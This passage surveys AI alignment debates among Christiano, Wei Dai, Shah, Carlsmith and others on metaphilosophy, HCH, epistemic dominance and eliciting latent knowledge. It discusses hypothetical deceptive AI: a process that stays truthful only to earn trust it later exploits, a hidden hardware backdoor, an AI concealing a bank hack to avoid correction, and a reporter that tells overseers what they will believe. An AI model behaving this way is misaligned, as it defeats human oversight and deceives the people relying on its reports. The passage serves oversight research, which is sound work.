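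Christiano hoped that people who no longer had to worry about food, shelter or disease could make progress on the problem by deliberating for a long time. He developed this idea in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). People would leave making money and fighting wars to aligned AIs, and take their time working out what they want. If the AIs protected them well enough, the outcome of the competition wouldn't distort their conclusions. He expected persuasion to undermine the separation between deliberation and competition, because people learn from talking to each other but can also use conversation to manipulate.

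In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether people can deliberate well without competition. Good habits of reasoning may have spread largely because the societies that had them won wars or became rich. He feared that without that pressure, standards of argument might drift as fashions in clothing do. He pointed to political discussions around him as evidence that standards were already getting worse. Christiano didn't see much evidence for permanent decline.

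Wei Dai and Christiano also estimated how much of the future's potential value would be lost because people fail to deliberate correctly. Wei Dai said it was "easily >50%". Christiano guessed 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. Neither offered a calculation. Even Christiano rated the problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and thought it received a tenth to a hundredth as much investment. One of his largest concerns about AI, after alignment, was that people would be able to lock in a bad view permanently, and he favored restricting some kinds of binding commitments.

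### Will AI widen the gap?

Shah was more hopeful that a corrigible AI would help with the philosophy. Wei Dai replied that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. In his view, if people had made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrived, the AI probably wouldn't help much, especially compared with how much it would speed up technology.

Shah then identified their real disagreement as whether AI makes the gap between technological and philosophical progress grow faster than it would have anyway. People are already better at technology than at philosophy, so technology could keep moving faster even if AI weren't the cause.

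Wei Dai had two main reasons to think so. Scientists and engineers can test their results against the world, while philosophers have no equivalent test, so it is safer to push machine learning hard in science and engineering. Companies also have more to gain from technical ability than from philosophical ability, so they will probably spend more on it.

Shah answered that experiments are slow and produce little data, whereas a lot of philosophy is already on the internet for models to learn from. He expected AIs to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, because he thought they would develop in a similar way. He even saw some reason for the gap to shrink, since humans are only "just barely" capable of philosophy and there might be more room for improvement in it. He called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong, and removed his optimism from the newsletter item he was writing.

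Wei Dai agreed that AIs might pick up philosophical ability as humans did, for reasons nobody understands. But he asked how people would know whether such an AI was helping them or leading them astray. Shah accepted that this was a strong argument.

AI's recent record in mathematics is some evidence for Wei Dai's side. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open mathematical problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

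But people can check the answers to these problems, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, while nobody can check a theory of consciousness that way.

A similar count seems hard to make for philosophy, because philosophers rarely agree that a problem is solved. So the mathematical results don't show how much AI has sped up philosophy, or whether the gap is growing. A model's philosophical writing may also impress people without being right.

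### Training an AI to be sure of its values

In December 2025 Wei Dai gave a new reason for pessimism. Philosophers disagree about what values are and whether there are objective moral truths, and no theory has conclusive arguments behind it, so a philosophically competent AI should be uncertain about both questions. Humans might be wrong about objective morality, if there is one, so the AI can't be certain that it should do what they want.

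Training an AI to be completely aligned could therefore damage its philosophical reasoning. It might become convinced that there are no moral truths, because that belief fits best with serving people. It might accept uncertainty in general but avoid applying it to its own values. Or it might learn to hide its doubts. Corrigibility has a similar problem, since a competent AI would often have to accept correction from people who are mistaken about important things.

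This is a problem for Shah's hope that a corrigible AI would help with philosophy, because training it to be corrigible might also make it worse at philosophy. Wei Dai said he had only recently thought of the argument and was unsure how much weight to give it. The argument also assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs affect how it behaves. One commenter suggested dividing the work between systems that research philosophy without acting on it, systems that plan on behalf of people, and simple tools that follow instructions. That might avoid the conflict, but people would still need a way to judge the first kind of system's philosophy.

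Very few people are working on any of this. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Wei Dai described the positions of four people he had talked to. The first expected the first aligned AI to gain a big lead and hand the philosophical questions to uploaded humans. The second was fairly sure that their own unpublished idea would work, but was too busy to discuss it. The third thought about the subject in the back of their mind, and the fourth considered it important but was better suited to working on intent alignment. A commenter doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy, and argued that people make more progress by testing their ideas in the real world, for example by building a company. Wei Dai considered it a real possibility that there is no correct way, and wished more people were studying that possibility.

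Dai was still raising the issue in 2026, when Fin Moorhouse interviewed him for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed whether a good future requires people to come to share the same philosophical views, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

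### How much philosophy has to come first

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, agrees with much of Wei Dai's view. Like Dai, he thinks of philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, and he thinks a good future probably depends on getting questions about consciousness and ethics right. But he denies that people have to answer these questions now, or even find a method that is sure to answer them. Instead, he writes, "We need to take the next few steps well."

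He also expects sufficiently advanced AIs to become capable of good philosophy by default, though perhaps not as early as people need. He worries more about whether they will be inclined to do it in ways that people would endorse. There may be no objectively correct way to extend human ethics to new cases, so teaching an AI to do it could be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

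Carlsmith points out that many philosophical mistakes are survivable, and that recognising the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone, as bad doesn't take sophisticated philosophy. If a well-behaved AI is unsure about a philosophical question, it can often ask people. Wei Dai doubts this, and Carlsmith comes much closer to his view by making an exception for manipulation. An advanced AI has to avoid manipulating people even in situations they can't understand, so it has to extend the concept of manipulation in a way they would accept. People can't leave that problem until later, because the AIs they would use to work on it may already be able to manipulate them.

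## Whether HCH can understand what a trained model knows

People know many things they can't put into words, but the people in HCH can share only what they write down. If important knowledge is lost that way, HCH may be less capable than the people in it, and may be unable to oversee the models it trains.

### Small pieces and lost knowledge

One way to protect people from messages that corrupt whoever reads them is to show each person only a tiny piece of the task. If there are only a billion possible short questions, a developer could in principle record the answer to each and look for bad behavior. Christiano had proposed something like this and called the result an "impoverished overseer".

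In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argued that this precaution loses much of what makes a human overseer useful. A fluent translator can't write down everything they know about two languages, and needs to read a whole sentence to use that knowledge. If the tree splits the sentence into fragments, nobody in the tree can translate as well as the translator could.

Wei Dai thought being helpful works in much the same way. He builds a mental model of the person, uses it to interpret the request, and weighs the request against the person's values and need to stay in control. But he can't explain how he does most of this. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and wouldn't notice when a sentence had two meanings.

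The system could instead learn these skills from the outside world, for example by questioning people. Wei Dai saw the same dilemma there, because big questions might corrupt the people answering, while small questions wouldn't draw out everything those people know.

Christiano called this a reasonable objection but not a decisive one. He replied, in part, that an AI can make mistakes without being incorrigible. Wei Dai had imagined asking an AI to make money and having it secretly hack into a bank because it didn't know he would object. Christiano considered this an easily avoided failure of competence, but thought the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. Wei Dai accepted that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigible", which doesn't require any particular level of skill.

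Christiano hoped to find a small "core" of reasoning that stays corrigible as it is amplified, and that gets better at modelling users and noticing ambiguity as it receives more computation and data. He didn't expect it to be good at either at first. Wei Dai worried that until the core improved, the AI would have to refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano thought the AI might be more dangerous than a human assistant, but saw reasons for and against this.

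Christiano also sketched how people could translate by working on small pieces. In one test sentence, "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" couldn't sit still for long. People in the tree would try every way of cutting the sentence in two, list the plausible meanings of each half, and judge which pairs of meanings fit together. He admitted that finding a less obvious reading, that the undisciplined children tended to be unable to sit still, might require a much deeper tree or a search through a very large database.

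Wei Dai asked whether people working on such small pieces would just be "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm that a computer could run instead. Christiano replied that people can still do more with small inputs than a hand-written program can. But he thought the greater advantage of amplification was that it could train a fast model to approximate an algorithm that works but is hopelessly slow. He gave about a 50% chance that, if the method worked, it would start from such an algorithm.

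Splitting a task can also make it harder to learn. For example, a neural network might learn to predict a property of a molecule directly from measurements. A tree that reasoned to the answer might have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, which could be much harder for a model to learn. Christiano replied that the tree should find whatever structure allows the ordinary network to predict well. Sometimes that structure would be an opaque rule that happens to work, and he would then need a separate argument that it was safe to use.

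### What it means to know everything a model knows

*Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) tries to define what such an overseer would need. For example, a model might write a story by copying from an obscure book, and an overseer who hasn't read the book might reward the model for originality. To oversee the model safely, the overseer needs to know whatever the model knows about where the story came from.

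The definition depends on what it means for a computation to "know" or "believe" something. If a system answers questions, Christiano takes its answers as its beliefs. For other computations, he allows any reasonable way of inferring beliefs from what they do. If a chess program keeps giving up pawns to develop its other pieces faster, someone might say it believes that faster development is worth more than the pawns. He doesn't define "reasonable" precisely, but the person inferring the beliefs must not do the difficult reasoning themselves. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't count as knowing that Fermat's last theorem is true.

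The next step is to compare two sets of beliefs. It would be too strict to require the better-informed one to be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact can push some estimates the wrong way. Christiano therefore asks which set of beliefs an observer would trust. Let 𝔼 be the observer's expectations, and let 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² be the two sets of beliefs. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about the two sets:

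𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

In other words, the observer still expects X to be what 𝔼¹ estimates, whatever they learn about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose 𝔼¹ gives an 80% chance of rain and 𝔼² gives 30%. An observer who learns both numbers should also say 80%, because 𝔼¹ already reflects any useful information in 𝔼².

Christiano uses this to define two properties:

- **Epistemic dominance:** a question-answering system epistemically dominates a computation C if its stated beliefs dominate every set of beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to C.
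- **Ascription universality:** a family of systems is ascription universal if, for every computation C, the member of the family matched to C epistemically dominates it.

The definition refers to a family because some computations are too complex for any fixed system. The system can have more resources when C is more complex, and in practical versions it can also inspect C, including a neural network's weights and training data.

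Suppose a model proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the model knows about the backdoor, a universal overseer does too. The model could still be right by luck when it makes an assumption that the overseer considers silly. Universality means only that an observer doesn't expect the model to have an advantage over the overseer.

Wei Dai's dilemma about small pieces also applies to the definition. If the observer has knowledge they can use only on large inputs, a tree of people restricted to small inputs lacks that knowledge and can't be universal from the observer's point of view. Christiano suggested judging the tree from a similarly restricted point of view. One reader saw no reason to trust that point of view over their own. Christiano compared a favorable judgment from the restricted point of view to learning that you would expect an AI to be safe if you didn't know much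 chemistry. He thought this should be quite reassuring, but he also saw it as a sign that the definition needed improvement.

In related work, Christiano assumed, without proof, that HCH is universal if given modestly more computation. Under this assumption, HCH with a computing budget of kN, where k is a constant, would epistemically dominate any computation that HCH could simulate with budget N.

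### Ramanujan and the house numbers

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu questioned whether HCH could be universal. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them new. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. He said his family's goddess inspired his work, and he described visions of scrolls covered in mathematics.

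Zhu imagined an AI that proves theorems by reasoning as Ramanujan did. He agreed that explicit verbal steps are enough to check such theorems. But he didn't see how breaking reasoning into verbal steps could reproduce the intuitions that led Ramanujan to his theorems, and he understood universality to require reproducing those intuitions.

One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan immediately answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

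The numbers to the left add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

Substituting p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x gives the Pell equation p² − 2q² = 1. Its smallest positive solution is p = 3 and q = 2. Replacing p with 3p + 4q and q with 2p + 3q turns each solution into the next.

| p | q | Houses on the street, n | Chosen house, x |
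|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99 | 70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577 | 408 | 288 | 204 |
| 3,363 | 2,378 | 1,681 | 1,189 |

Only n = 288 is in the right range, so the house is number 204. The fractions p/q approach the square root of 2, and each comes from cutting off that number's continued fraction, 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + ...)), at a different point.

One reader thought this made Ramanujan's answer much less mysterious. An experienced mathematician could plausibly spot the Pell equation within a minute, the link between Pell equations and continued fractions is famous, and Ramanujan had spent a lot of time on continued fractions.

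The reader gave another example. When the mathematician G. H. Hardy visited Ramanujan in hospital and said that his taxi's number, 1729, was dull, Ramanujan replied that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. But Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan filled before he went to Cambridge, says Ramanujan had written this fact down years earlier. Berndt believes that Ramanujan worked out every step of his results.

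This is a good reason not to think Ramanujan's mind was fundamentally unlike other mathematicians'. But it doesn't answer Zhu, who had the same doubt about every mathematician since Ramanujan. Someone who has practised for thousands of hours recognises a pattern before they can explain it. HCH would have to acquire that ability through written messages, or find another way to know everything that ability reveals.

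### The cost of reverse engineering

Replying to Zhu in the comments, Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem prover, work out why it succeeds, and then reproduce the same kind of reasoning. He found this plausible, but saw no reason for it to be quick. The people in the tree might first need to develop a new theory of how to reason about unproved mathematical claims, and then notice that the program uses an approximation of that theory to guide its search.

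Wei Dai worried that the number of steps needed for reverse engineering might grow faster than in proportion to N. Suppose N is 1,000,000 steps and k is 10. Under Christiano's assumption, HCH needs 10 million steps to dominate the program. If reverse engineering takes N² steps instead, HCH needs a trillion, which is 100,000 times as many. No fixed k would be enough, because the gap keeps growing with N. Wei Dai thought the number of steps might grow even faster than any power of N.

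Another commenter suggested that, for at least one use of universality, HCH could reject any computation it couldn't understand within kN steps. That could be safe, but HCH would also reject useful programs that were too hard to understand, and less cautious developers would keep using them.

Wei Dai then considered what would happen if the overseer did understand everything in the model. Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to its internal numbers, each intended to improve its score a little. An overseer who understood the whole network and provided the score would in effect be programming it by hand, nudging it from a random starting point towards the program they wanted, and there are probably more efficient ways to write a program.

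In a March 2019 follow-up post, Wei Dai argued that if these analogies hold, iterated amplification probably can't compete with ordinary machine learning. Programming by nudging seems less efficient than letting AIs write software in whatever way works best. And that kind of programming is presumably less effective than unrestricted machine learning, or machine learning wouldn't be the standard to beat. He asked readers to explain what was wrong with the analogies.

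### Trusting a method because it works

Christiano answered that an overseer needs to know what the model knows, which is less demanding than understanding everything it does. His example was linear regression, a standard way to fit a straight line to data. It probably doesn't know anything that its user doesn't, but running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand. So an overseer can rely heavily on training and still know what the model knows.

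An overseer can also use an intuition "because it works". Suppose a process P keeps suggesting theorems, and every one that people check turns out to be true. People can then reasonably trust P on new theorems, and HCH can make the same argument in words by asking how often P has been right.

The difficulty begins when P knows something that its record doesn't reveal. For example, P might have goals of its own and tell the truth only to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. Its record would be perfect until then. To epistemically dominate P, the overseer would have to know about the plan.

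Wei Dai pointed out that a good record might not justify much confidence even in less sinister cases. Compare two hypotheses:

- **Always true:** everything P says is true.
- **True where checked:** P's statements are true only in the cases that people can check.

Suppose that before seeing any evidence, the overseer assigns a probability of 1.0% to "always true", 0.9% to "true where checked", and the remaining 98.1% to the hypothesis that P is right half the time by luck. If P then passes 20 checks in a row, the probability of the luck hypothesis falls to about 0.005%, because the chance of guessing right 20 times is less than one in a million.

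But P would pass every check under both of the other hypotheses, so the overseer can't use the record to choose between them. Their odds stay at 10 to 9, which puts "always true" at about 53% and "true where checked" at about 47%, and a million more successful checks wouldn't change that. If a scheme depended on ten independent judgements of this kind, the chance that all ten were right would be about 1 in 600.

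Christiano asked where the figure of nearly 50% came from, which is a fair question because the result depends entirely on the starting probabilities. If "true where checked" started out a thousand times less likely than "always true", it would end at about 0.1%. Such a low starting probability might be reasonable, since P would need some way to tell which statements people can check, but an AI that learns about its overseers could well be able to do that.

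Christiano also thought that unreliability outside the checked cases probably wouldn't be catastrophic by itself, but would be if P were actively trying to push the system off course. This narrows the overseer's task, but the overseer still has to find out whether P is doing that, and P's past answers don't reveal it.

*Towards formalizing universality* suggests a way to get evidence from inside a program. Christiano imagined a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to rules. Each row stands for a fact about the world, but the rows are unlabelled. An overseer could search for labels that explain both why the rules match known facts and why the forecasts are accurate. If one set of labels explains both, it may be a simpler explanation than coincidence, and the overseer would have some reason to trust the rest of the table.

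He described this reasoning as very speculative. He was tentatively optimistic about overseeing AIs that design other AIs, because an overseer who understood the designer's reasons would also understand why the new AI should work. He worried much more about opaque programs that work for reasons no one can explain.

A recent mathematical proof illustrates the difference between checking a result and understanding how an AI found it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities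 certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Because a computer checked the entire proof, people can accept the theorem without reading all 17 million lines or knowing how Claude came up with the ideas, even if Claude is reliable only where people can check. This fits Zhu's view that explicit steps are enough for verification. But the check certifies only the theorem, not anything else Claude may have learned, such as which other conjectures are likely to be true or which methods are worth trying next. An overseer that epistemically dominated Claude would have to know those things too.

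### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, published the report *Eliciting latent knowledge* with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. They take up much the same problem, but start from an already trained model and ask how to get it to report what it knows.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI could know that the diamond is gone while correctly predicting that the video will look normal. The developer wants to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

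The developer can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer correctly. An honest reporter would say what the AI knows, but another kind would predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers throughout training and disagree only when the camera has fooled the person, which is when the developer most needs the truth. More training examples of the same kind can't separate the two reporters, which is the same problem as in Wei Dai's calculation.

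Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favor the honest reporter, such as penalizing complicated reporters, but described a case in which each might fail, and they left the problem open. The Alignment Research Center later explored a less ambitious goal, detecting when a model produces a familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason. In the vault example, an alarm would go off if the video looked normal for a different reason than it had during training, even if nobody could say why.

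In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues looked for knowledge directly in a model's internal activity. They searched for a pattern that behaves as truth should, giving a statement and its negation opposite values. They didn't need people to label the statements as true or false, but they needed known answers to test the method. Their results therefore don't show whether it would find what a model knows about questions that people can't answer.
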